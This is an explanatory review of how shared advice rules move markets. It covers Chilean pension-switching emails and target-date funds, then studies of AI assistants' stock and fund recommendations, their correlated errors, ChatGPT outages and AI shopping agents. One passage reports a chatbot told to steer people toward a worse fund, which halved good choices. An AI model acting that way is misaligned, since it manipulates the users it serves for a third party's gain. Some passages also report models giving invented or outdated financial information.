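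The average switch involved $2 billion, of which about $340 million was Chilean stocks, or 0.48% of the shares available to trade. In Jiang and colleagues' data, S&P 500 index funds bought just over a tenth as much of their market in an average quarter. Dividing the 1.06% price change by 0.48% gives a multiplier of about 2.2, which is close to the estimates for single American stocks. But the estimate compares one day's price change with several days of trading, and it comes from a small market with few investors able to take the other side.

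The price also returned to normal within three weeks, while the firm changed its advice only about once every two months in this period. Other investors had therefore absorbed the trade before most followers switched back. This means the Chilean multiplier describes a temporary disturbance, unlike the lasting effect that economists attribute to index funds.

The switches moved prices and trading volumes most in the ten largest companies, because these dominate the pension funds' portfolios and smaller Chilean shares rarely trade. Stocks that the switches affected more also became more volatile. When a switch meant buying an extra 1% of a company, the monthly volatility of its shares was 0.6% to 1.8% higher.

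The advice also affected the currency market, which it wasn't about. Fund A kept about 75% of its money abroad and fund E only 6%, so a switch between them forced the pension companies to buy or sell almost $850 million in pesos. Aldunate and colleagues found that the exchange rate moved by an average of 0.59% within a few trading days across 82 recommendations. The price of copper, Chile's main export, and the other usual drivers of the peso did not predict when the recommendations would come. A separate study for Chile's central bank, Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde's *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market*, also found that the exchange rate became more volatile around these transactions.

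### How the funds and the authorities responded

To prevent sudden flows, Chile already barred funds from transferring more than 5% of their assets in a day. If savers asked for more, the fund had to serve them in the order in which they applied. In the published version of their study, Da and colleagues conclude that trading restrictions on the funds made the flows worse. The likely reason is that savers at the back of the queue switched after earlier trades had moved prices. Anyone who expected a rush therefore had a reason to join it quickly, much as depositors do in a bank run, even if they thought the advice was worthless.

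The pension companies prepared for the next email by holding more cash. They also replaced some of fund A's Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds, which are easier to sell. Modelo, whose customers were 24 years old on average, saw much larger flows than its competitors after each recommendation, and the cash holdings of its fund A grew about twice as fast.

Cash earns little over a working life, so savers who had never heard of Felices y Forrados also earned less. Da and colleagues estimate that a 10-point change in cash holdings costs a saver the equivalent of 0.10% a month in risk-adjusted returns. Their calculation assumes that stocks have a monthly volatility of 20%, a typical figure for a full year, so the real cost is probably closer to 0.10% a year.

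Until 2021, Chile regulated personal pension advisers but not firms that sent the same message to everybody. In January of that year the head of the CMF, the country's financial regulator, told a committee of Congress that mass switching between funds increased short-term volatility without changing long-term trends. Transfers had at times exceeded 20% of fund E's assets, according to the CMF's *Joaquín Cortez expuso en Comisión de Trabajo de la Cámara de Diputados* (2021). A law passed that April brought mass advisers under supervision. In July the CMF and the pension regulator issued detailed rules requiring them to register, post collateral and report to the authorities.

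Felices y Forrados closed in 2021 because it could not meet new capital requirements, which Aldunate and colleagues say the government introduced largely to push such firms out of the market. In 2023 a court found the firm guilty of false advertising and fined it about $40,000. The decision was under appeal later that year.

Chile then went further with a 2025 reform that will replace the five existing funds with funds organised by age and assign savers to them automatically, according to the Subsecretaría de Previsión Social's *Minuta Reforma Previsional*. Savers will not be able to switch their compulsory contributions, as AChM's 2025 presentation *Reforma de pensiones desafios pendientes y beneficios del cambio* explains. The change is due in April 2027, and Lira's *Implementación de Fondos Generacionales* describes the new funds as target-date funds.

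### A shared rule that trades against the market

A target-date fund is for people who plan to retire around a particular year, such as 2050. It usually starts with 80% to 90% of its money in stocks and the rest in bonds. About 25 years before the target date, it begins slowly shifting money into bonds, until stocks make up 30% to 40% ten years after the target date. Since 2006, American employers have been able to make these funds the default in their retirement plans. Target-date funds and similar funds with a fixed mix held less than $8 billion in 2000 and almost $6 trillion in 2021.

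Parker, Schoar and Sun (2020), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2023, studied a side effect of this design. Suppose a fund has $50 in stocks and $50 in bonds, and stocks rise 20% while bonds stay flat. The fund now has $60 in stocks out of a total of $110. To get back to half and half it has to sell $5 of stocks and buy bonds. In general, for each dollar in the fund, it has to sell

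*S(1 − S)(Rₛ − R_b)*

where *S* is the target share of stocks, *Rₛ* is the return on stocks and *R_b* is the return on bonds. The amount is largest when *S* is 50%. A fund with 90% in stocks would sell only $1.80 in the example, so funds for people near retirement do most of the trading.

Many retail investors put more money into stocks after a good month, while target-date funds do the reverse. Parker and colleagues found that, of the stock trades the rebalancing formula predicts, the funds between 2008 and 2018 made 44% in the same month as the price change, 70% by the end of the next month and 83% by the end of the month after that. Some large funds that hold index funds rebalance within a day.

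Rebalancing by target-date funds offsets some trend-chasing. When stocks beat bonds by 10% in a month, the average American stock fund receives new money worth 0.4% to 0.8% of its size. That inflow is more than 20% smaller for funds in which target-date funds own a tenth of the assets. Parker and colleagues estimate that rebalancing cancels about a fifth of trend-chasing flows across all stock funds.

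The effect also appears in stock prices. When stocks beat bonds by 1% in a month, a company with an extra 0.7% of its shares held by target-date funds returned 0.028 percentage points less than a similar company. If stocks beat bonds by 10%, the difference would be about a quarter of a point. The effect lasted around three months and did not exist between 1987 and 2005, before the funds became large. Parker and colleagues found the same pattern in S&P 500 companies, which target-date funds own more of, but the strictest version of that test was statistically weak.

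These findings all compare some stocks with others. Parker and colleagues calculate that the effect on the market as a whole is still too small to detect, and rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose funds with $6 trillion sell 2% of their assets, or $120 billion, after stocks beat bonds by 10%. About two-thirds of their stocks are American, so they would sell about $80 billion of American stocks, or 0.15% of the American market's value in 2021. Even with Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier of 5, these sales would reduce a 10% rise by less than one percentage point.

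The Covid-19 pandemic provided a harder test. Parker and Sun (2023), in *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, sorted stocks by the share that target-date funds owned in 2018. From 2019 to 2022, monthly volatility was 11% for the fifth of stocks with the most target-date ownership and 14% for the fifth with the least. Target-date funds tend to own large companies, which are usually steadier, but the relationship remained when Parker and Sun controlled for company characteristics. Investors as a whole also put money into American stock funds while the market was falling in 2022, whereas their flows had closely followed returns between 2008 and 2011. This change may be partly because trend-chasers left funds to trade shares directly.

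Smaller price movements aren't always an improvement. A fund that sells after every rise also sells when stocks have risen for good reasons, so prices respond less to real news about dividends. The rule also connects markets that might otherwise move separately. If bond prices fall, target-date funds have to sell stocks to buy bonds, which pushes stock prices down too.

### Why the results were opposite

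Millions of Americans in target-date funds follow nearly the same formula, so a shared rule doesn't by itself make a market unstable. The direction of the trades matters more. Target-date funds sell assets that have just risen, whereas the portfolio insurance of 1987, which was just as mechanical, sold assets that had just fallen.

The direction of trading explains less of the Chilean case, because Felices y Forrados chased trends only weakly. If it had given the opposite advice every time, its followers would have tended slightly to trade against the previous week's price moves, but they would still have moved billions of dollars within days for no good reason. Target-date funds trade in proportion to the price change, selling 0.15% of the market after a 10% gain by the rough estimate above. A single email from Felices y Forrados led savers to trade three times that fraction of their market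 after an ordinary week.

Timing matters because other investors need time to take the other side of the trades. Many target-date funds spread their trades over months, and anyone who knows the formula can roughly predict them, but nobody outside Felices y Forrados knew what its next email would recommend. Trading at the same moment is harmful mainly when the trades push prices away from where they should be. A large target-date fund that buys stocks on the day of a crash helps because it acts quickly.

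Other investors also responded differently. In Chile, they had a reason to trade against the followers once the price had moved, and the effect disappeared in three weeks. In the United States, betting against the target-date funds would have lost money. Parker and colleagues calculate that trading in the same direction as the funds earned a total of 20% to 40% between 2010 and 2018, after adjusting for risk, so some professional investors may have done the same.

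### Robo-advisers and copy trading

Robo-advisers are automated services that choose and maintain a portfolio for each client. Parker and colleagues note that some automated advisory programmes now keep a fixed mix of stocks and bonds, as target-date funds do. To keep that mix, the programmes also have to sell stocks after stocks rise. Parker and colleagues did not measure the programmes' effect on prices separately, and the effect they attribute to target-date funds may include some of it, because the programmes and the funds trade at similar times.

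Copy trading is closer to the Chilean case. A platform repeats one investor's trades in the accounts of everyone who chose to follow that investor. Chilean savers had to read an email and file a request, which spread the switches over several days, but automatic copying removes that delay. The effect on prices should then depend on how much money follows one investor and how large the market is. Copied trades in Apple shares are much less likely to move the price than copied trades in a small company's shares.

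A fixed mix calms the market only while it stays fixed. Parker and colleagues excluded quarters in which a target-date fund's share of stocks jumped by more than 5%, because the manager had probably changed the plan. Including those quarters barely changed the results for flows and prices, so such changes were probably too rare or too small to matter. A manager who changed every saver's plan at once every few weeks would be acting much more like Felices y Forrados, and an update to an AI model could have a similar effect on the people who rely on it.

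## What AI assistants recommend to investors

An assistant that told everyone to buy an index fund would affect markets much as index funds do. One that told everyone to buy Nvidia would send money to a single company, and one that changed its advice every few weeks would resemble Felices y Forrados. Researchers have seen assistants give advice similar to each of these, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded.

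### When people ask how to invest

In *AI Financial Advice*, Taha Choukhmane and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write to an assistant in their own words, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. One 25-year-old wanted to know where to put money now that interest rates were falling. The researchers sent these questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and used a second model to turn its written answers into dollar amounts. Then they simulated 1,000 people who followed such advice every year from age 22.

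The simulated savers held about 65% of their money in stocks on average, and the share declined from about age 45. Nearly all of it was in diversified funds. By retirement, about 35% of savers also held some individual stocks and half held assets such as gold or cryptocurrency, but these holdings averaged 2% to 3% of their savings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

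The survey told people to ask about stocks and safer options, which invited answers about funds rather than particular companies. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 32 models the profiles of 64 invented investors and got similarly sensible portfolios. The portfolios generally suited the investors and would have performed as well in the past as professionally managed ones, though the models showed signs of favouring each investor's home country.

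Advice like this might concentrate the fund industry more than the stock market. Fewer than 3% of the people in the American survey named a specific investment product, but 7% of GPT-5.2's answers recommended one from Vanguard and 3.4% recommended one from iShares, both large providers of index funds.

Such advice probably wouldn't steady the market the way target-date funds do when they sell stocks after a rise, because GPT-5.2 tends to tell people where to put new savings and leaves their existing holdings alone. In the simulation, the share of each saver's portfolio held in stocks moved almost exactly as much as market returns alone would have moved it. Giving the model the saver's full portfolio didn't change this.

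When a question mentioned the wider economy, usually a fear of inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 points less in stocks. If savers with $1 trillion followed this advice and all mentioned a recession in the same month, they would sell about $20 billion of stocks, or 0.04% of the American market at its 2021 value. One Felices y Forrados email moved more than ten times that fraction of the Chilean market. But the researchers measured the reaction in ordinary questions, and it could be larger in a real panic.

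### When people ask for stocks

AI assistants give quite different answers when they must name companies. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 16,200 questions to seven models, five times each. The questions combined details such as the investor's budget, time horizon and appetite for risk. Most told the model to recommend one kind of investment, such as stocks, without explanation.

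When asked to recommend stocks, Qwen-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, put 31.57% of all the money into Apple. That is nearly the combined share of the seven largest companies in the S&P 500. All seven models had Microsoft among their three most favoured stocks. Six had Apple in their top two, but Meta's Llama 3.1 showed no preference for it. GPT-4o typically named 3.5 stocks per answer and included Microsoft in about 83% of its answers.

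Zhi and colleagues also compared the full lists of stocks that appeared in each model's answers. The most similar pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, had an overlap of only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. This overstates the variety, because a stock that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared a thousand times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list had 2,961 stocks, so most of them could be missing from another model's list even if both models recommended putting much of the money into the same few companies.

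In the same experiment, the models' recommendations depended heavily on the question. In 450 of the questions, the models could choose between stocks, mutual funds, savings accounts and cryptocurrencies. Qwen-Plus put 65% of the money into mutual funds, and GPT-4o favoured savings accounts. Of the seven models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, gave stocks the largest share.

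In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the models for a stock portfolio that would beat a market index over a year, and separately asked them to manage an existing portfolio. Starting in August 2025, they recorded the answers every day for nearly a year. Collecting answers in real time avoids a common problem in such tests, where a model picking stocks for a past year may have been trained on data showing which ones did well.

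According to *AI managed household portfolios*, ChatGPT 5.0 chose about twenty stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia. Gemini 2.5 Flash typically held only four or five stocks. On average, chip companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios. The portfolios had a beta of 1.6, so if the market fell 10%, they would tend to fall 16%. ThinkAdvisor reported that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated over time.

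The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7% over six months. They beat stocks of similar size, valuation and recent performance by only 0.6%, which could easily be chance. ChatGPT 5.0 replaced about 3% of its actively managed portfolio each day, and Claude about 9%, so trading costs could have cancelled out a small gain.

The chosen companies received nearly ten times as much news coverage as the average company, and Carlin and colleagues think that this attention drives most of the recommendations. If they are right, a company whose rising share price makes headlines would be recommended more often, which could raise its price again. Nobody has tested this feedback loop. Even without it, investors who followed such advice would put a far larger share of their money into the largest technology companies than an index fund does, since an index fund buys each company in proportion to its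 market value.

Some of the advice is wrong. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on stock predictions. The models made errors about financial concepts, carried early mistakes through to their conclusions, and used outdated or invented information.

### What investors do with the advice

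Whether the fund advice or the stock tips matter more depends on what people ask and what they then buy. The best evidence so far is in *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026), which uses records from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform. Mezzi gave its customers an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and the records link their questions and the assistant's answers to the customers' later trades.

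Customers started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in the investments of those who had started and those who had not. Using the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. Poor diversification costs investors some of the return they could expect for the risk they take. That cost fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

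Customers chose when to start using the assistant, and someone who has just decided to manage their money properly might try it and buy an index fund in the same month. The platform could also see customers' accounts at several institutions. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026) attributes the effect to personalised advice. (Gupta supervised Baldinger's research.) An assistant that knows nothing about a user's holdings may persuade fewer people.

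People also follow bad advice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. A company that runs a popular assistant could therefore probably move a lot of money between funds by changing the assistant's instructions.

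Assistants may also bring new people into the stock market. *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research* (LeCompte, 2026) describes an experiment by Cara Damm and colleagues in which 374 people chose between two exchange-traded funds and cash, then reconsidered using a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Damm and colleagues conclude in their paper's title that language models expand participation in the stock market but also strengthen people's habit of seeking confirmation. New participants matter because money entering the stock market seems to move prices more than money switching between stocks.

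### How much the advice varies between clients

Two people who ask the same model for help may get different portfolios, which would make their trades less alike. To measure how much the portfolios differ, Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models build a portfolio for each of 1,000 invented clients from the same 20 investment products. The clients' age, income, savings and other characteristics varied independently.

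Concentration is measured with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared portfolio shares. A portfolio with everything in one holding scores 1, and one with five equal holdings scores 0.2. The similarity score for two clients' portfolios is the part they have in common divided by everything that either client holds. If two clients have a fraction *o* of their money in the same products, that score is *o*/(2 − *o*). The table converts the average score back into a rough value of *o*.

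| Model | Concentration | Concentration with web search | Money in common between two clients | Money in common with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.13 | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.19 | 0.15 | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.20 | 0.15 | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 53% | 60% |

The portfolios were moderately diversified, and two clients with quite different lives typically had around half their money in the same products. Web search spread each client's money more widely, but with the three newer models it also made clients' portfolios more alike. Ross and Lo suggest that searching steers the models towards the same current products. Because the experiment has no human advisers for comparison, it can't show whether 60% is unusually high for a menu of 20 products.

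Similar portfolios needn't disturb the market, since everyone in the same index fund also holds the same portfolio. The risk is that the advice could change for many people at once, and Ross and Lo found one way that might happen. In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommended portfolio, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable model, used the other information more evenly. The models recommended stocks to aggressive clients and bonds to cautious ones. If a crash made many people describe themselves as cautious, the assistants would probably recommend bonds to all of them at once.

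### Copying others and thinking alike

Economists say investors are "herding" when they ignore their own information and copy others. Investors can also make the same trade independently, because they have the same information and reason about it in the same way. Sushil Bikhchandani and Sunil Sharma called this "spurious herding" in 2001. With AI models, the most likely cause is shared priors, meaning similar beliefs and habits the models acquired from similar training.

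In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, replacing its 32 finance professionals in London with four language models. Traders take turns deciding whether to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, and the price moves with each trade. Before deciding, each trader sees the price, all earlier trades, and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

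In the simplest version, the best strategy is always to follow the private signal. The models followed it in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When traders were unsure whether there was any news to trade on, the models followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models never copied the crowd in either version. In the simplest version, they ignored their signals in just under 10% of decisions, and in all of those they traded against the majority.

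The models' independence came partly from mistakenly ignoring what earlier trades implied. A trader with a good signal and no other information should value the asset at 70, and one with a bad signal should value it at 30. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the models used these values without adjusting for the earlier trades. One model received a bad signal when the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, calculated a value of 30, and bought.

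The models did copy if Hansen and Lee told them explicitly when copying would be profitable. With this guidance, in the version with uncertain news, copying was the best choice in 82% of decisions and the models copied in 47%. Telling them to act as professional traders who maximise profits, without this guidance, barely changed their behaviour. A financial firm that tuned a model for profit might therefore get more herding than from the standard model, but only if the firm knew when herding was profitable.

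Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk of everybody using the same model, but one of their side experiments shows what it could look like. They labelled good news red and bad news green, the reverse of the usual colors, and explained the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. If thousands of investors had relied on that model, they would all have made the same mistake without seeing each other's trades. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not make this mistake.

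*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often models from different companies agree. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily Buy or Sell calls on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. None of the models was given the others' answers. In 189 cases, all three made a call on the same stock on the same day. All three calls were Buy in 97.0% of these cases when markets were calm, and in 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen over the previous month.

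The correlation between the three models' errors was 0.96, so a majority vote was no more accurate than a single model. This correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because models that all recommend buying a stock are bound to be right or wrong together. The comparison also leaves out every case where a model recommended holding the stock. DeepSeek recommended selling in 205 of its 746 calls, but hardly ever on days when all three models made a call, so the comparison misses most of its disagreement with the others. A human analyst might also have recommended buying most of these stocks.

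Still, models from three different companies leaned the same way even though they couldn't copy one another. Zhang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 300 language models, most strongly among the larger and more accurate ones. This makes shared training a plausible cause.

Some models also recommended buying less often after prices fell. Buys dropped from 82% of DeepSeek's calls in calm markets to 68% after a fall, and from 97% to 88% of Gemini's. Claude's share barely changed. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia lost 47% of its value. A saver with 19% of their money in Nvidia, the share in ChatGPT 5.0's portfolio, would have lost about 9% of their money on that stock alone. Advice to keep buying through a fall is bad for such a saver if the price keeps dropping, but it adds no selling to the market. DeepSeek's shift towards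 selling would make a fall slightly worse if many people followed it.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes offline

The clearest evidence from real markets comes from ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, found 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American stock trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. The known causes, such as database failures and software bugs, were unrelated to the stock market, so if trading changed during the outages, the loss of ChatGPT is a likely reason.

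The study covers 2,340 stocks that retail investors trade often. For each stock, it compares each five-minute period during an outage with the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Cost of trading (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility over five minutes | −9.0% |
| Firm-specific part of volatility | −12.1% |
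| Industry-wide part | −20.6% |
| Market-wide part | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved less in step during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common pattern in their price changes explained 11.4% of the variation, compared with 17.0% at other times. One would expect this if ChatGPT normally gives many investors similar ideas about many stocks. Retail investors also did more to dampen price moves during outages, trading against overnight price changes nearly six times as strongly as usual.

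Retail selling tended to push prices down for a few minutes, and the fall reversed over the next three to five days. The reversal was weaker during ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT was helping investors overreact together, though most of the estimates behind this conclusion are only marginally significant.

Several checks support the result that people trade less without ChatGPT. It holds when the study leaves out days with company news, inflation figures or Federal Reserve minutes, and the study finds no significant effect when it shifts the outage dates a day earlier. The volatility figures are harder to believe. Retail investors account for a minority of trading, so it is surprising that a 6% fall in their trades would accompany a 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility. Some professionals probably lost ChatGPT too, which could explain part of the drop. Chance may also have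 played a part, because the study has only one stock market to observe and 21 outages is a small sample.

The most direct measure of herding, the gap between retail investors' buying and selling in each stock, was not significantly different when ChatGPT was available. If ChatGPT had led investors to take the same side of trades, the gap should have been larger. The gap did fluctuate less then, which Xiaoxue He reads as a sign that investors were making similar decisions. It could equally mean that their trades cancelled each other out more reliably. The data contain no individual accounts or conversations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

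Evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, however, suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people diversify. Xiaoxue He cites a 2025 study by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that the ban made the stocks in investors' portfolios more correlated and the portfolios more volatile, without improving returns. Both results could be true if ChatGPT led each investor to a more balanced portfolio while also prompting many of them to trade at the same moment.

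### What supervisors say

The risk that financial supervisors usually call "herding" is closer to shared priors. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that widespread use of AI could make firms' methods more alike and so make markets more correlated, according to Hansen and Lee's summary. The AI agents in Breeden's "market meltdown" scenario could also all react alike without observing one another.

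Xiaoxue He lists the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the European securities regulator among the bodies that have raised the same risk since 2023, and notes that evidence for it is still scarce. The outage study covers retail investors over minutes, whereas the Financial Stability Board is concerned about the models that financial firms use. No experiment described here found the leading assistants telling everybody to sell.

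Some researchers inside these institutions are less pessimistic. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could reduce bubbles, since the models they tested copied the crowd less than professionals did, though the paper gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's. They also cite Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who argue that AI will make future crises more intense because it reacts to shocks so quickly.

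Investors who copy each other and investors who reach the same answer separately call for different remedies. Hansen and Lee say that more transparency and pauses in trading can reduce harmful copying. Transparency about other people's trades would do little for investors who reach the same answer separately, and a pause would help only if their assistants gave different advice when trading resumed. Supervisors worried about shared priors need to know how similar the assistants' answers are, including those from competing companies. Zhang's record is a start, but it covers only 24 stocks.

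## What AI assistants buy for shoppers

A chatbot asked for stocks can name twenty companies, but a shopper who needs a washing machine usually buys one. A model that slightly favors one machine may therefore pick it almost every time, giving that machine a large share of sales. Most experiments on this use simulated shops because few people let an agent complete a purchase yet.

### Eight products on a page

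Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built ACES, a simulator in which an AI model shops at a mock online store. They copied eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from staplers and toothpaste to washing machines. The model gets a screenshot of one category's eight listings in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. Its instructions are to find a good product of that kind for a typical person, with no details about that person.

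Researchers estimated market shares by running each product category 1,000 times, changing only where each product appeared on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire, a fitness watch, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Random choice would have picked it 12.5% of the time. Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers had no sales.

It is hard to say whether 45% is high, because Allouah and colleagues did not show the same pages to people. People choosing from those eight watches might buy a well-known Fitbit about as often. The experiment does show that the most frequently chosen watch depends on the model, so a watchmaker's sales could depend on which assistant its customers use.

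### What sways the choice

In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues made 500 random versions of each category's page. They shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a tag, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product *j* has a score *Uⱼ* that adds up the effects of its price, position and other features. The chance of the assistant choosing it is

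*P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)*

where the sum runs over all eight products. The table shows what happens to a product that the assistant would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The rows for position, price and reviews come from putting the published estimates into the same formula.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
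| Gets an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The estimated price elasticities are between 1.6 and 2.2, similar to those for human shoppers. So unlike index funds, these assistants are less likely to choose a product when its price rises. But other features can easily outweigh price. For GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a 91% price increase.

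All three models favoured products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain ranked list of product data also made little difference, so the preference doesn't come from how the models read images.

AI assistants can also miss small price differences. When one of eight identical products was 1% cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 missed it 9% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it 64% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever did. When the models explained a wrong choice, they sometimes dismissed the low price as a display error.

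These models are now old. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in a poster also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describe the same pattern. Models still differ in which products they choose and which positions on the page they prefer, and they still favor products the platform endorses and penalize sponsored ones.

The position effects may be weaker in assistants that reason before they choose. Allouah and colleagues left these assistants out of their main experiments. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning.

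### When an update changes the bestseller

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. They reran the experiment with the same products, prices and ratings, and market shares changed a great deal. The Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25 percentage points. The most popular office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft.

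The effect of position changed too. The preview version's odds of choosing a product were about 7% lower if it was in the top row, while the released version's were about 80% higher. A seller who had paid for a good position would have seen its value change suddenly with the release.

A model's choices can shift without a new version. Between early August and late September 2025, the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed almost the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash began choosing products in the top row more often.

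The effect of a model update on a real shop depends on how many buyers let the model choose. If one buyer in ten let this model choose a watch, and the others behaved as before, a 25-point drop in how often it picks the Versa would lower the Versa's share of the whole market by 2.5 points. If the Versa started with 10% of the market, it would lose a quarter of its sales. Since shops can usually restock, the change would probably affect sales more than prices.

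After a model update, as after an email from Felices y Forrados, many people change what they buy at the same time, with no news about the products. The Chilean firm's followers knew they had been told to switch. But a shopper who buys one lamp every ten years would never notice that the assistant's answer had changed since last month, so the company whose sales fell might be the first to find out.

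### When the assistant knows who is asking

The ACES instructions probably make the assistants look more alike than they would be in real use. Asking a model the same question 1,000 times on behalf of a typical person is a good way to find its default choice, but real shoppers have different budgets and tastes, and many will mention them.

The newer models in ACES nearly always followed simple requests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes when only one product on the page fit the request, such as a pink mousepad or a watch under $25. Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only with colours, 3.8% of the time. So shoppers with different requests will end up buying different products.

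When Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a broader instruction, to put price first, a 10% price cut raised the odds of a product being chosen by 165%, compared with about 18% without the instruction. The instruction also removed most of the "Overall Pick" tag's effect in all three models.

That strong reaction could make people's purchases more alike. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that AI agents treat a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule, while people are far less sensitive to such signals. A person on a tight budget might still pay a little extra for a watch they like. If a million people tell their assistants that money is tight, the assistants may all pick the cheapest watch, much as the investment models in Ross and Lo's experiment sorted clients by stated risk tolerance.

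*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on whether giving a model a user profile restores variety in its choices. In one simulation, models given different occupations and incomes spent money much as a varied population of households would. Other studies found that models follow profiles inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and sometimes fall back on stereotypes. If so, AI assistants would buy roughly what people with ordinary tastes want but nudge people with unusual tastes towards the average product.

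These errors matter for the market if many assistants share them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that in a large market where assistants misread their users in unrelated ways, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If many assistants lean towards the same marketplace or brand, the mistakes add up.

There is some evidence that AI models tend to recommend the same products. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, surveyed the product recommendations of frontier models in 161 categories. In 28 of them, every model had the same dominant first choice. In the other 133, the models did not all agree so clearly, which is more variety than the stock recommendations would suggest.

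Evidence from real purchases is scarce. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace in the company's San Francisco office where Claude agents traded employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Each agent interviewed its user about what they might sell or buy, and had $100 to spend. This is closer to real use than ACES, because the agents knew something about their users and the goods changed hands. But second-hand belongings are mostly one of a kind, so no item could become a bestseller, and the experiment provides little evidence about concentration.

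### Reviews bring sales, and sales bring reviews

The table above suggests a feedback loop: a popular product collects more reviews, an assistant is more likely to choose a product with many reviews, and the extra sales bring in still more reviews. News coverage may similarly lead chatbots to recommend famous companies, but for reviews the size of the effect is known.

Suppose products A and B are identical, but A has twice as many reviews. By the ACES estimates, GPT-4.1 would choose A about 1.67 times as often as B. If buyers of both leave reviews at the same rate, A gains 1.67 reviews for every one that B gains. Since 1.67 is less than 2, the ratio of A's reviews to B's slowly falls. The ratio would keep growing only if doubling a product's reviews more than doubled its sales, and none of the three models reacted that strongly.

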